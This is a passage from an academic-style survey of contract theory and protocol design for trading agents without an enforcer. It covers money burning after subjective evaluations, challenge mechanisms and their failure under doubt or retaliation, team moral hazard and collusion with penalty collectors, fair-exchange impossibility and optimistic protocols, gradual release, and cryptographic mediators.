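Partners who trade repeatedly can end future trade instead of destroying money. In Levin's model, when only the buyer can evaluate the work, the buyer reports its evaluation after each round and ends the relationship if performance was poor. The buyer gains nothing by dismissing the seller, so it isn't tempted to lie.

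Suppose the buyer pays a flat price each week, high enough to give the seller the whole gain of 1 from careful work. The buyer then neither gains nor loses by ending the relationship. At δ = 0.9, the relationship is worth 7.5 to the seller under Fuchs's formulas, and the buyer must end it with probability 0.37 after each bad analysis. Discounted by a week, the seller's expected loss from that threat is 0.37 × 0.9 × 7.5, which is again 2.5. The average gain per week falls from 1 to 0.75, the same loss of 0.25 as before. If δ is below about 0.77, even certain dismissal is too weak a threat, because the parties can't destroy more than their future trade is worth.

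Fuchs found that the buyer can reduce the loss by saying nothing until several deals are complete. Suppose there are two deals and no discounting, and the contract burns 25 if both analyses are bad and nothing otherwise. A careful seller has a 1% chance of producing two bad analyses. Taking no care over one of them saves the seller 1 but raises that chance to 5%, which adds 0.04 × 25 = 1 to its expected loss and exactly cancels the saving. If the seller is careful, the expected loss is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 for the pair, or 0.125 per deal.

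The saving arises because one threat now covers both deals. Burning money less often doesn't alone explain it, because the amount burnt rises in proportion. Pooling also halves the most that a neutral judge could save on each deal.

The seller must not learn how the first analysis went. If it knew the first was good, the threat would be gone and it would take no care over the second. Fuchs shows that without discounting, any informative feedback makes this contract unworkable. A buyer must therefore avoid revealing its opinion, for example by quickly ordering a follow-up.

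The other limit is the size of the penalty. For ten deals reviewed together, the amount burnt after ten bad analyses would have to be 2.5 billion, and a careful seller would have a one in ten billion chance of losing it. No one could post such a deposit. When the penalty is dismissal, it can't exceed the value of future trade. At δ = 0.9 the buyer can't pool even two deals, because dismissal after two bad analyses would need a probability above 1. Pooling two becomes feasible at a δ of about 0.97. In the published version of his paper, Fuchs (2007) accordingly finds that longer review intervals are preferable but harder to implement, and that the loss almost disappears if the players are very patient.

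Greater patience reduces the loss here, unlike with the public signal in the previous section, because the buyer controls when the news comes out and can delay it longer. Fixed review periods are generally not the best contract, though. Fuchs shows that the buyer can usually do better by considering the seller's whole record when deciding whether to end the relationship.

### Good faith and the reasonable person

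Courts limit a buyer's freedom to declare itself dissatisfied. In the leading American case, General Motors hired Baystone to extend a Chevrolet plant in Indiana, and Baystone hired Morin to put up aluminium siding. The contract made the work subject to General Motors' approval. General Motors' representative rejected the siding because the finish didn't look uniform in bright sunlight from a sharp angle. Baystone replaced the siding and refused to pay Morin the remaining $23,000.

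The jury had to decide whether a reasonable owner should have been satisfied, regardless of what General Motors actually thought. Morin won, and the appeal court upheld the result in *Morin Building Products Company v. Baystone Construction* (Posner, 1983). Posner's opinion follows the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, which prefers the reasonable-person test wherever it is practicable. A minority of courts ask only whether the buyer rejected the work in good faith, so an unreasonable rejection stands if the buyer was honestly dissatisfied.

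Even under the majority rule, the test is good faith when quality is a matter of taste. Someone who commissions a portrait wants one that pleases him, so he may reject it if he honestly dislikes it, even if connoisseurs would approve. A steel plant may not reject pig iron because the pieces aren't pretty. Posner considered the factory wall more like the pig iron, since the contract called for unpainted aluminium, which the trade defines as non-uniform.

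Some buyers have had more freedom over ordinary goods. *Matter Not Involving Personal Element*, part of an older treatise on contracts, cites a buyer of land who could refuse a marketable title if he was dissatisfied with it in good faith.

Posner reads a reasonableness requirement into a contract because the parties would probably have written one in themselves. A seller that accepts the risk of arbitrary rejection will want a higher price, and General Motors had little reason to pay more for the right to reject a factory wall arbitrarily. If the contract clearly gives the buyer that right, Posner would enforce it even when the rejection is unreasonable.

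Under the reasonable-person test, a jury judges the goods in the buyer's place, which works if outsiders can assess their quality. Under the good-faith test, the court must find out what the buyer really thought, which the buyer can hide. Suppose a court exposes one false rejection in five and orders the buyer to pay the bonus of 2.5 it owed. The buyer still keeps the bonus the other four times, so it lies. Each exposed lie would have to cost it 12.5 in total to make honesty worthwhile. The law is therefore weakest against a dishonest buyer when the contract depends on the buyer's taste.

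### Bias or ignorance

The best argument for letting the buyer judge is that the buyer knows most about the work. Lang notes that firms rely on subjective evaluations partly because such evaluations track the employer's real objectives more accurately than objective measures do, and partly because employees find them harder to manipulate.

The argument is weaker than it looks if an outsider's mistakes would be random. If a judge gets one verdict in five wrong, in either direction, careful work raises the chance of a favourable verdict by 0.24 instead of 0.4, so the bonus has to rise from 2.5 to about 4.17. The mistakes move money between the buyer and the seller but don't destroy any, and the parties can adjust the basic price to compensate. If neither party minds risk, this judge still saves the whole 0.25, less the fee. Random error becomes a serious problem only when the judge is close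 to guessing. If 45% of verdicts were wrong, the bonus would have to be 25.

Predictable mistakes by the judge do more damage. If long reports full of charts impress the judge, and padding takes less effort than careful work, the seller will pad. Raising the bonus doesn't help, because it rewards padding too. Baker and colleagues found the same problem with imperfect objective measures. A buyer that knows what it needs would not be fooled by padding.

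But the buyer's knowledge helps the contract only if the buyer has a reason to reveal it. A buyer that calls everything bad conveys less than a judge who is right slightly more than half the time. The choice between them depends on whether keeping an informed buyer honest costs more than the outsider's fee plus whatever the seller wastes on impressing the outsider. The buyer should clearly decide whether a portrait is acceptable, but an outsider can learn most of what matters about a factory wall from the trade's own definition of the material. General Motors knew its plant better than an outsider would, but this didn't obviously lead to a better verdict, since there was evidence that the replacement siding it approved had the same stripes.

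An outsider's advantage may also be smaller than it appears when the outsider judges well. A competent seller can usually assess the same work that a competent stranger can. The seller's opinion will then often match the buyer's, so relying on the two parties' reports already loses almost nothing. The parties would still need somebody to collect the reports and make sure the burnt money is gone, but that person wouldn't have to understand the analysis.

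## Using the parties' own reports when the enforcer cannot see

An enforcer that can't tell good work from bad can still hold money, ask the parties what they saw and pay out according to their answers. If the buyer and the seller both know the quality for certain, the enforcer could have them report it at the same time and fine them both when their reports differ. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, because a party that expects the other to report honestly does best to do the same. But the parties can also settle on a false report, since if each expects the other to say "bad", both will say "bad" even when the work is excellent.

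*Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) shows that the enforcer can eliminate the equilibria in which the parties report falsely, without inspecting the work, by taking their reports in turn and letting one party challenge the other.

### A challenge and a test

Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, explain the method with an example from the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore. A buyer values a good at 14 if its quality is high and at 10 if it is low, and both parties know which it is. They want the price to equal the value, because a seller that gets 4 more for high quality will provide it whenever the extra cost is below 4. The procedure has four steps:

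1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If it says "high", it pays 14 and gets the good.
2. If the buyer says "low", the seller either accepts this and sells for 10, or challenges it.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays the enforcer a fine of 9, and the enforcer offers it the good for 6.
4. If the buyer takes the offer, the seller receives the 6 and also the fine of 9. If the buyer refuses, the seller has to pay the enforcer 9 as well, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

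The offer at 6 tests whether the good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer. The buyer has lost its 9 whether or not it accepts, so it compares buying the good for 6 with an even chance of getting it for free. If the good is worth 14, buying leaves the buyer with 8 and the even chance is worth 7, so it buys. If the good is worth 10, buying leaves it with 4 and the even chance is worth 5, so it refuses. Any price between 5 and 7 would distinguish the two cases.

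Suppose the quality is high and the buyer says "low". The seller knows that the buyer will accept the test offer, so it challenges and gets 15 instead of 10. The buyer would end with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1. It can foresee this, so it tells the truth and gets 0 instead. If the quality really is low, the seller knows that the buyer would refuse the offer. A challenge would then give the seller a 50% chance of keeping a good worth 10, minus a fine of 9, for an expected payoff of −4 instead of 10, so it doesn't challenge. Truthful reporting is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, and nobody pays a fine in it.

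Aghion and colleagues use a theorem of the economist Eric Maskin to show that no scheme with a single round of simultaneous reports can do this. If a pair of reports leads to a sale at 10 and is an equilibrium when the quality is low, it is also an equilibrium when the quality is high. The buyer then likes a sale at 10 even better and the seller likes it just as much, so neither has a new reason to change its report. In the version with stages, selling a high-quality good at 10 would depend on the buyer's threat to refuse the test offer, and a buyer offered a good worth 14 wouldn't carry out the threat.

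Moore and Repullo prove that stages like these can implement almost any rule linking outcomes to what the parties know, provided there is money or some other divisible good. Three stages are enough, and under reasonable conditions the method works with only two parties. Moore and Repullo acknowledge that their general constructions are complicated and present them to show what is possible rather than what is realistic. When the parties can transfer money freely, a simple version like the one above is enough.

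The test also needs a good that the enforcer can still withhold. A buyer that has read a market analysis keeps what it has learnt whatever the result of the coin toss, so it would refuse the offer at any price. A data feed suits the test better, because the buyer can judge a sample while the seller can still cut off the rest.

### Contracts on payoffs

If the method works, it removes much of the difficulty with terms that no outsider can verify. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, went further and argued that the parties don't need to foresee what they will trade, as long as they can forecast their possible payoffs, with probabilities, and can commit not to renegotiate. The contract states which payoffs each side should get in each case. When the time comes, one party fills in the physical details, and challenges backed by fines keep that party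 honest.

In the simplest example, the parties know that some good will be worth v to the buyer, but not which one. They agree that the seller will later describe a good and that the buyer will either take it for v or refuse and pay nothing, so the seller earns money only by describing the right good. On this reasoning, Hart's power plant could sign a contract that specifies how much the coal must be worth to the plant and leaves the ash content to be settled later.

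*Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014) points out that if mechanisms could make observable information verifiable, they would undermine many core results in the economics of contracts and organisations.

Maskin and Tirole give examples where the argument doesn't apply. Suppose a worker who makes an effort produces a blue widget, one who doesn't produces a red one, and nobody cares about the colour. A contract that mentioned colour could pay the worker for blue and protect it from the risk that the widget turns out badly despite its effort. If the parties didn't think of colour beforehand, their reports can't reveal it afterwards, because neither party's preferences depend on it. Similarly, a test choice can't reveal whether a seller was careful but unlucky, even though it can reveal how much a buyer values an analysis.

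### A little doubt about what the other party knows

The seller challenges because it is certain that a buyer who says "low" about a high-quality good is lying. Aghion and colleagues replace this certainty by giving each party a private reading of the good's quality that is almost always right. Suppose high and low quality are equally likely, the seller's reading is wrong about once in a hundred, and the buyer's is wrong once in ten thousand.

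Suppose the seller gets a high reading but the buyer says "low". If the seller believes the buyer is honest, it will conclude that the buyer got a low reading. The buyer's reading is much more accurate than the seller's, so there is a 99.5% chance that the quality is low and a challenge would fail, and the seller doesn't challenge. A buyer with a high reading can predict this, so it says "low" and saves 4. Honesty cannot be an equilibrium here, because the buyer can lie safely if the seller expects it to be honest.

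Aghion and colleagues prove that no equilibrium comes close to the original plan, in which the buyer always tells the truth and the seller challenges every lie. The parties can still limit the damage by randomising. With these error rates, there is an equilibrium in which a buyer with a high reading lies about 3% of the time and a seller with a high reading challenges about four in five announcements of "low". The seller has reason to challenge because the buyer sometimes lies, and the risk of a challenge keeps the buyer from lying more often.

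Doubt does more harm if the low reading is almost certainly right whenever the two readings differ. There is then an equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. If the seller did challenge, the buyer would infer that the seller had a low reading and had challenged by mistake, so it would value the good at only 10 and refuse the test offer. A seller with a high reading would end with −2 after that refusal, compared with 10 for not challenging. In this equilibrium the price is 10 whatever the quality, so the seller has no reason to provide anything better.

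According to their general theorem, if a mechanism with stages implements a rule that simultaneous reports can't, some arbitrarily small doubt gives it a bad equilibrium. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the harmful doubts are, and in the example the buyer has to make a rather strange inference from the challenge. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) argues that each party typically knows its own preferences better than anybody else does. Such a buyer wouldn't defer to the seller about how much it valued the good. This weakens the second example, but the buyer in the first example already knows its own preferences best.

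### Buyers who punish a justified challenge

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested Moore and Repullo's mechanism in the laboratory, both with perfect information about the good's value and with a small amount of uncertainty. Even with perfect information, it failed to produce truthful reports in a substantial number of cases.

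Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, blame the large fines, which provoked people to retaliate against legitimate challenges. In Hart and Moore's example, a buyer that has lied about a high-quality good and lost 9 through the seller's challenge can take the test offer and keep 8, or refuse it and expect 7. Retaliating by refusing costs the buyer 1 and costs the seller 17, since the seller goes from 15 to −2.

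A seller that expects such a refusal will not challenge the lie. On these figures, it does better to stay silent if more than about 29% of the buyers it catches lying would retaliate. If sellers challenge fewer than four in five lies, even a buyer that would never retaliate gains by lying.

Fehr and colleagues found that the theory explains the observed behaviour once it accounts for people's wish to retaliate against unkind treatment. They used this adjusted theory to design a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. The problem therefore seems to lie more in how the standard mechanisms punish than in relying on reports. Hart and Moore's example could also be improved by dropping the seller's fine, which is unnecessary because a false challenge would leave the seller with 5 instead of 10 even without it. Challenging would then remain worthwhile until about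 62% of caught buyers retaliate.

A software buyer that only maximises its payoff would accept the test offer rather than refuse it out of resentment. But software may bring the problem back in another way. The mechanism works only if the buyer's threat to refuse is empty. If the buyer's operator can publish unchangeable code that refuses every test offer, a seller that reads the code will never challenge.

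### Why a team's penalties must leave the team

Both fines in the buyer's and seller's procedure can go to the enforcer, and in the earlier scheme for honest evaluations the parties had to burn money. Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) found a similar need for money to leave the group when people produce something together. In the model, as described in Border's *Moral hazard in teams*, outsiders observe only the team's total output, so each member's pay can depend only on that total. Budget balance means that the members' shares always add up to what they produced.

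Suppose two agents build a forecasting tool together and split its value equally. Each can add 4 to the value by doing work that costs it 3. An agent that works receives only 2 of the 4 it adds, so it loses 1.

| | Second agent works | Second agent shirks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent works | 1 each | first −1, second 2 |
| First agent shirks | first 2, second −1 | 0 each |

Adding 1 to every payoff turns this into the trade example, with working in place of performing.

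A different split won't solve the problem. An agent works only if it gets at least 3 of the extra 4, so each would need three quarters of the value, which both can't have. Setting the shares separately for each level of output doesn't help either. When one agent shirks and output falls from 8 to 4, each agent must lose at least 3, because the enforcer can't see which of them was responsible. Together they must lose at least 6, but output has fallen by only 4, so at least 2 more must go from the agents to somebody else.

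With the equal split, each agent already loses 2 when either one shirks. A further penalty of 1 each, paid to an outsider, therefore makes an agent willing to work if it expects the other to work. In a team of n members whose output varies continuously, full incentives require each member to lose one unit for every unit of output lost, so the members together lose n units for each unit the team loses.

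The outsider doesn't have to watch anyone or find out who shirked. Holmstrom sees this as a new role for the principal, the party that hires the team. He suggests that it gives firms whose owners and workers are partly separate an advantage over partnerships that share out everything they make.

If both agents pay a fixed penalty whenever output is below 8, both shirking is still an equilibrium, because an agent that works alone still pays the penalty. If the penalty instead rises with the shortfall, at slightly more than 1 per agent for every 4 units of missing output, working is the better choice whatever the other agent does.

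Holmstrom's remedy assumes that members are indifferent to risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that it doesn't generally work when members dislike risk, but that such teams may be able to motivate their members without an outsider. Under his "massacre" contract, low output leads to punishment for every member but one. In the two-agent example, a coin toss after low output could decide which agent pays the other a large sum. The money stays within the pair, and an agent that dislikes risk will work to avoid the toss.

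### An outsider that profits from failure

An outsider that collects the penalties would like the team to fail. *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (Eswaran and Kotwal, 1984) uses this to explain why firms so often pay supervisors to watch their workers, even though penalizing the whole team would save the cost of supervision.

Suppose each of the two agents owes the outsider a penalty P if output falls short. An agent that shirks while the other works gains 1 before the penalty, so it loses P − 1 overall. The outsider collects 2P from the two agents. If P is 1.5, the shirking agent loses 0.5 and the outsider gains 3, so the outsider can secretly pay that agent 1 to shirk and both come out ahead. A heavier penalty increases their joint gain from this deal, because the outsider's gain exceeds the agent's loss by P + 1.

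The money comes from the agent that kept working, which loses 2 + P. That agent would pay to stop the deal, and if all three negotiated openly, they would stop it, because shirking destroys work worth 4 to save a cost of 3. The danger is therefore a secret deal between two of them.

The enforcer in the buyer's and seller's procedure has a similar opportunity. Moore and Repullo note that the enforcer nets both fines after a false challenge, or 18 in the example. When the quality is low and the buyer honestly says so, a false challenge costs the seller 14, so the enforcer can pay the seller 15 to make one and keep the remaining 3. With more than two parties, Moore and Repullo would give the fines to a third party to the contract instead, but that party would then gain from a false challenge.

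An enforcer must therefore not profit from breach. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, works out when the party that collects the penalties can gain by cheating, and designs a payment scheme for it that removes the incentive. The obvious starting point is a flat fee paid whether or not the team delivers, but that leaves open where the penalties should go.

### Destroying the penalty

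If the enforcer destroys the penalties, nobody gains from a shortfall. But the two agents would rather split the penalties, as with the money burnt after a bad report. With P at 1.5, they would recover 3 between them. An agent that shirked would then end with 2, compared with 1 if it had worked, so the penalty would deter neither agent.

The enforcer has to refuse to return the money, but a flat fee gives it no financial reason to refuse. The agents could offer it 0.1 to give the money back. If it demanded 2 of the 3, each agent would lose 1 after a shortfall, which is just enough to make working worthwhile. But the enforcer would then gain 2 whenever the team failed, and it could again pay an agent to shirk. A flat fee therefore works only if the enforcer is also unable, or firmly unwilling, to take money for letting the parties off.

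Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that renegotiation threatens the challenge procedure in the same way. Suppose the buyer has lied about a high-quality good, the seller has challenged, and the parties can agree to split the 18 in fines instead of paying them to the enforcer. If the buyer refuses the test offer, it gets its 9 back and still has a half chance of the good, worth 7. Taking the offer would leave it with −1, so it refuses. The seller also ends with 7, less than the 10 it would have had by not challenging.

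Maskin and Tirole doubt that rational parties have to accept renegotiation. The parties could register their contract publicly and carry out the procedure in front of an arbitrator. They could also add a clause that voids any secret second agreement and lets whichever party produces evidence of one collect a large penalty from the other. Each party would then have a reason to reveal such an agreement. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* answers this criticism with a 1999 model that is meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. Maskin and Tirole list its approach among those in which nobody can stop two willing parties from tearing up a contract, because a court becomes involved only when one of them sues.

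Maskin and Tirole also suggest a gamble that keeps the money between the two parties. After a failed challenge, the challenger pays the other party a random amount, chosen so that the gamble is worth nothing to the receiver but the challenger would pay a lot to avoid it. The receiver then has no reason to make a justified challenge fail. Like Lang's gambles, this works only on a party that dislikes risk.

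The clause against side deals also has a gap, which Hart pointed out to Maskin and Tirole. The parties can route the forbidden deal through a middleman neither has dealt with before, so that no second contract exists between the two parties. Banning all business with outsiders would close the gap but would also block a lot of legitimate trade. Maskin and Tirole suggest applying the ban only after one party has departed from the agreed procedure.

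## When a protocol can replace the third party

A protocol is a fixed sequence of messages that both sides agree to follow. If a protocol never left either agent at risk of being cheated, two agents could swap an analysis for a payment without a third party to hold the money or collect fines. Computer scientists call an exchange fair if, at the end, either both parties have what they were promised or neither has gained anything of value.

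A fair exchange is more demanding than an equilibrium. It protects an honest agent even from one that cheats for no reason or whose machine crashes halfway through, while repeated trade only gives each agent a reason not to cheat.

### Why one side can always stop

Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that no protocol can guarantee a fair exchange between two parties alone. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner summarise the argument in *Fair Exchange*. Suppose a fair protocol exists. It has to end, so in some round the seller first has everything it needs to collect the payment. The buyer sends the message that completes the payment, and a buyer that distrusts the seller will send it only if it already has the analysis from an earlier round. But then the buyer could have stopped just before sending this message and kept the analysis without paying, so the protocol isn't fair.

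Encrypting the files doesn't help, because the agents then have to swap the keys, which raises the same problem. Sending both files at the same moment doesn't help either, since an agent can hold back its own file and still receive the other's. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) prove that fair exchange is impossible even on a network that delivers messages within a known time, unless everyone trusts an identified process in advance. On the internet, where a message can take any length of time, a waiting agent can't tell whether the other has quit or the connection is slow.

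Two agents can't reliably toss a coin by message. Suppose the buyer picks heads or tails and sends its pick in a sealed form that it can't change later. The seller announces its own pick, the buyer opens the seal, and the coin counts as heads if the picks match. The buyer knows the result first, so if it wants heads and sees tails, it can pretend its connection failed. If the seller then tosses a coin on its own, the buyer gets heads three times in four.

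Spreading the toss over more messages reduces this advantage but does not remove it. At every point, each agent has a fallback result that it would use if the other stopped responding. The two fallback results agree half the time before the first message, when they are independent, and always agree after the last. With m messages, at least one message must therefore raise the rate of agreement by 1/(2m) or more, and an agent that quits around that message can bias the toss by an amount of that order.

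The agents could agree that whoever goes silent loses the toss. That works if the toss decides who gets a prize that somebody else is holding, but it also punishes an agent whose connection really failed.

### Calling the third party only in a dispute

The simplest remedy is for both agents to send their files to a third party, which checks them and passes them on. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) describes this as foolproof but extremely costly, because the third party has to work on every exchange. In an optimistic protocol, the agents deal directly and call the third party only if something goes wrong. For the market analysis, one of the protocols that Pagnia and colleagues describe would work like this:

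1. The seller encrypts the analysis and sends it to the buyer. It also sends the key, locked so that only the third party can open it, and a signed description of the deal.
2. The buyer checks the signature and pays.
3. The seller sends the key, and the buyer opens the file.

If the buyer doesn't pay, the seller keeps the key. If the buyer pays but doesn't receive the key, it takes the locked key and the payment to the third party, which unlocks the key for the buyer and makes sure the seller gets its money. Neither agent can gain by stopping partway, so honest agents rarely need the third party, even though the protocol wouldn't be fair without it.

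Suppose the third party charges 0.5 each time it acts. If it handles every trade, it takes a quarter of the pair's gain of 2. If only one trade in fifty leads to a dispute, the average cost is 0.01 per trade. None of the earlier exchange protocols reviewed in *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (2022) takes such costs into account, even though these costs can make a protocol fail. The analysis is worth 2 to the buyer. If calling the third party cost more than that, a cheated buyer wouldn't call, and a seller that knew this could safely keep the key.

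The order of the steps depends on whether the third party can supply an item or take it back. It can supply the analysis if the seller doesn't, so the seller can wait for its money before releasing the key. If the third party can instead take an item back, as with some card payments, the owner of that item can safely send it first. Only the third party should have this power, because a buyer that could cancel its own payment after opening the file could get the analysis without paying.

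Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an optimistic protocol for swapping digital signatures, which can stand for items such as electronic cheques or airline tickets. Either player can force a fair end to the exchange in good time, without the other's cooperation. The simple protocol for the analysis doesn't give the seller this assurance, because once the seller has sent the encrypted file, the buyer can wait indefinitely before going to the third party with the money. Pagnia and colleagues don't consider this a disadvantage, because the seller will be paid whenever the buyer gets the key. But if the value of the analysis changes from day to day, the buyer in effect has a free option to buy at the old price. The seller needs a way to cancel, and the third party then has to record cancelled deals so that it can refuse to open those keys later.

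Other designs need even less from the third party. In *A fair protocol for signing contracts*, the judge keeps no records and settles a dispute with a simple computation, without looking at earlier verdicts. If both signers are honest, neither calls the judge.

### What the locked key doesn't guarantee

In the trade example, the seller's cost of 1 comes from doing the work carefully. Sending the key afterwards takes almost no effort. The seller's main temptation is therefore to encrypt an analysis thrown together in a few seconds and then follow the protocol perfectly, so that the buyer pays and receives the key to a bad analysis.

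If the third party can reverse the payment, the buyer can show it the file, and it can take the money back from the seller if the file doesn't match the signed description. The third party can instead check the analysis before the sale and certify the encrypted version, but this adds to its work on every deal.

Whether a protocol or a third party oversees the exchange, it needs a description of the goods that it can check. Pagnia and colleagues point out that it is easy to check a standard software package against a published fingerprint of the correct file, but hard to check a promise of "high performance". If the buyer asks for a text that contains certain keywords, a seller who learns what the test is can pass it by stringing the keywords together.

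A buyer that writes its own test could also cheat by submitting a program that sends the buyer a copy of the analysis and then reports that the analysis failed the test. The third party would cancel the sale, and the buyer would have the analysis for free. To prevent this, the third party has to run the test in a closed environment that no messages can leave. But some tests need to send messages, such as one that checks with the bank that nobody has already spent the digital coins.

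Lateness is even harder to judge. Only the receiver knows when a file arrived, so a buyer of stock market data can claim that it came too late to be useful, and the third party can't check.

The third party must also be honest and available. It has to keep its records through a crash and eventually answer every request. The agents need to know which program it runs, and Pagnia and colleagues say that in practice this means trusting the experts who inspected its code and hardware. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* adds that the third party must have no interest beyond completing the exchange, and enough leverage over the agents to make them complete it. An optimistic protocol reduces how often the third party acts, but the third party still needs all of these qualities when it does.

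### Releasing keys bit by bit

Two agents that won't use a third party at all can limit how far ahead either gets. Suppose each has sent the other an encrypted file, and they now exchange the keys one bit at a time. If one agent stops, both are missing nearly the same number of bits, and each can find the rest by trying every possibility.

This depends on the agents having similar computers. With 40 bits missing, there are about 1.1 trillion possible keys. A machine that tries a billion keys a second gets through them in 18 minutes, but one that tries a million a second needs almost 13 days, by which time a market analysis may be worthless. Pagnia and colleagues also note that neither agent knows whether the other will bother to finish the search. The agents also need a way to check each bit as it arrives, or one could send random bits.

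Other protocols aim only to make an unfair outcome unlikely. The chance that one side gets something and the other gets nothing falls to about 1/n after n rounds, so reducing it to 1% takes about a hundred rounds. Pagnia and colleagues consider these protocols impractical because they work only for particular kinds of contract or on networks with limited delays.

### Dividing a delivery into parts

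An agent that sells a data feed can deliver a little, wait for a small payment, and then deliver a little more. Dividing the delivery this way is one of the most natural answers to the problem of exchange between agents without enforcement, which Sandholm and Lesser (1995) studied in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*.

In the trade example, both sides can be split into ten equal parts, with the seller always going first. Each part of the feed is worth 0.1 to the seller and 0.2 to the buyer, and each payment is worth 0.1 to the buyer and 0.2 to the seller. If the buyer receives the tenth part and doesn't pay for it, the buyer ends with 2.1 and the seller with 1.8. When the seller delivered everything at once, a buyer that didn't pay ended with 3 and left the seller with 0.

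The buyer still gains 0.1 by skipping the last payment, and it will do so because it has no further trade to lose. Expecting this, the seller won't deliver the last part, so the buyer has no reason to pay for the part before it, and so on back to the first. The same thing happens in weekly trade when both agents know which week is the last. Dividing the delivery therefore doesn't help if both agents care only about their payoffs and will never meet again.

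Splitting the trade into parts becomes useful when the agents have some future trade to protect. The last payment is safe if future dealings are worth at least as much to the buyer as the 0.1 it would save by not paying. Earlier payments are then safe too, because a buyer that skips one also loses the rest of the delivery. If the agents repeat the whole trade every week and stop for good after a breach, future trade is worth δ/(1−δ) to the buyer. With ten parts, this value has to be at least 0.1, compared with 1 for an undivided trade, so the minimum δ falls from 1/2 to 1/11 (about 0.09).

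The parts don't have to be equal. Each later part brings the buyer a net gain equal to its payment, so the buyer will make a payment as long as it is no larger than all the later payments combined plus the value of future trade. Each part can therefore be half the size of the one before. With ten such parts, the last is 1/1023 of the whole, so future trade worth 0.001 of the whole is enough to make the buyer pay for it.

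| Way of dividing the delivery | Future trade needed | Most the seller can lose on an unpaid part |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 1 |
| Ten equal parts | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ten parts, each half the one before | 0.001 | 0.5 |

Making each part half the size of the previous one works with almost no future trade, but it relies heavily on the buyer judging its own interests correctly. If the buyer crashes or misjudges after the first part, the seller loses 0.5. Equal parts are safer when the buyer might do either.

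Either scheme works only if future trade is worth something to the agents. If a software agent can start again under a new name for less than 0.1, the size of each of ten equal payments, it gains by skipping the last one.

Smaller parts also mean more messages and more checking. If each part costs the pair 0.01 to exchange, ten parts cost 0.1, but a hundred cost 1, half the trade's value. The goods must also be divisible into parts of known value. Pagnia and colleagues give the example of a communication link, where each minute is worth about the same. But most of the value of a market analysis may be in a single sentence of advice, and a buyer that has read it doesn't need the rest.

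### Mediators that only recommend

Game theorists use the word "mediator" for third parties with very different powers. The weakest kind only tells each player what to do, and the player decides whether to obey. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Robert Aumann and notes that it can't solve a dilemma like the trade example. If a mediator tells the seller to perform, the seller still gains 1 by cheating.

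Recommendations help when an agent's best choice depends on what the other agent will do. Suppose two agents query the same data source, which slows down for everyone if both query it heavily.

| | Second agent goes easy | Second agent queries heavily |
|---|---|---|
| First agent goes easy | 6 each | first 2, second 7 |
| First agent queries heavily | first 7, second 2 | 0 each |

The mediator picks at random among the three outcomes in which at least one agent goes easy, and tells each agent only its own part. An agent told to query heavily knows that the other will go easy, so it obeys and gets 7 instead of 6. An agent told to go easy knows that the other is equally likely to go easy or query heavily. It expects 4 if it obeys and 3.5 if it doesn't. Both agents obey, and each gets 5 on average. In the equilibrium where each agent chooses at random on its own, each would get about 4.67.

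The mediator is needed to keep each agent's instruction secret from the other. If an agent told to query lightly learned that the other had been told the same, it would query heavily and get 7.

The agents can do this themselves with cryptography. The first agent encrypts the three pairs of instructions, shuffles them and sends them to the second. The second agent picks one pair and scrambles it so that the first can't tell which pair it was. It also adds a secret number to its own instruction before sending both instructions back. The first agent decrypts the pair, reads its own instruction and returns the other one, and the second agent subtracts its secret number to read it. Each agent now knows only its own instruction. The first agent also has to prove that its list contained the three agreed pairs, which it can do without revealing their order.

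The first agent learns its instruction before the second does and could stop there, as in the exchange of files. But here the agents still have a game to play, so they can agree that if one of them stops, the other will query heavily. The agent that stopped then does best by going easy and getting 2, which is less than it expects from either instruction. The threat is credible because querying heavily is the best reply to an agent that goes easy. However, the agents need to agree on who stopped, and an honest agent with a broken connection would also end up with 2.

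### How many agents can collude

Larger groups can replace a recommending mediator without relying on codes that are hard to break, as long as not too many members collude or fail. The reason is clearest when a group wants to hold a secret number that no single member can read. The group can use a random straight line whose height at zero is the secret, and give each agent the line's height at a different nonzero point. One point reveals nothing about the secret, but any two agents can combine their points to recover the line and read its height at zero.

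Now suppose one agent lies about its point when the group reconstructs the line. With four agents, only the original line passes through three of the reported points, so the group can identify the lie. With three agents, each pair of points gives a different line, and the group can't tell which is right.

To hide a number from k colluding agents, the group needs a curve that takes k+1 points to determine. If those k agents also lie, the group needs more than 3k members to recover the number. If t further agents may fail in arbitrary ways, it needs more than 3(k+t) members. If agents can go silent but can't lie undetected, for instance because each point is signed, it is enough for the group to have more than twice as many members as bad agents.

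The agents can draw a random number in this form without a dealer. Each agent picks a number, shares it out among the others, and then adds up the points it has received. The total is random as long as one agent chose at random. The agents can use this total to select everyone's instructions, but keeping the instructions secret from one another takes further rounds of calculation on the shares.

Two agents can't meet either limit, because one bad agent is already half the group. They need both the cryptography and the threat to query heavily. In a group of software agents, one operator may secretly run several members. A group of seven can tolerate two bad members, but an operator that runs three of them can read the secret and block its recovery. The group therefore has to know how many separate operators it contains, which it can't learn by counting its members.

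### Mediators that act for the players

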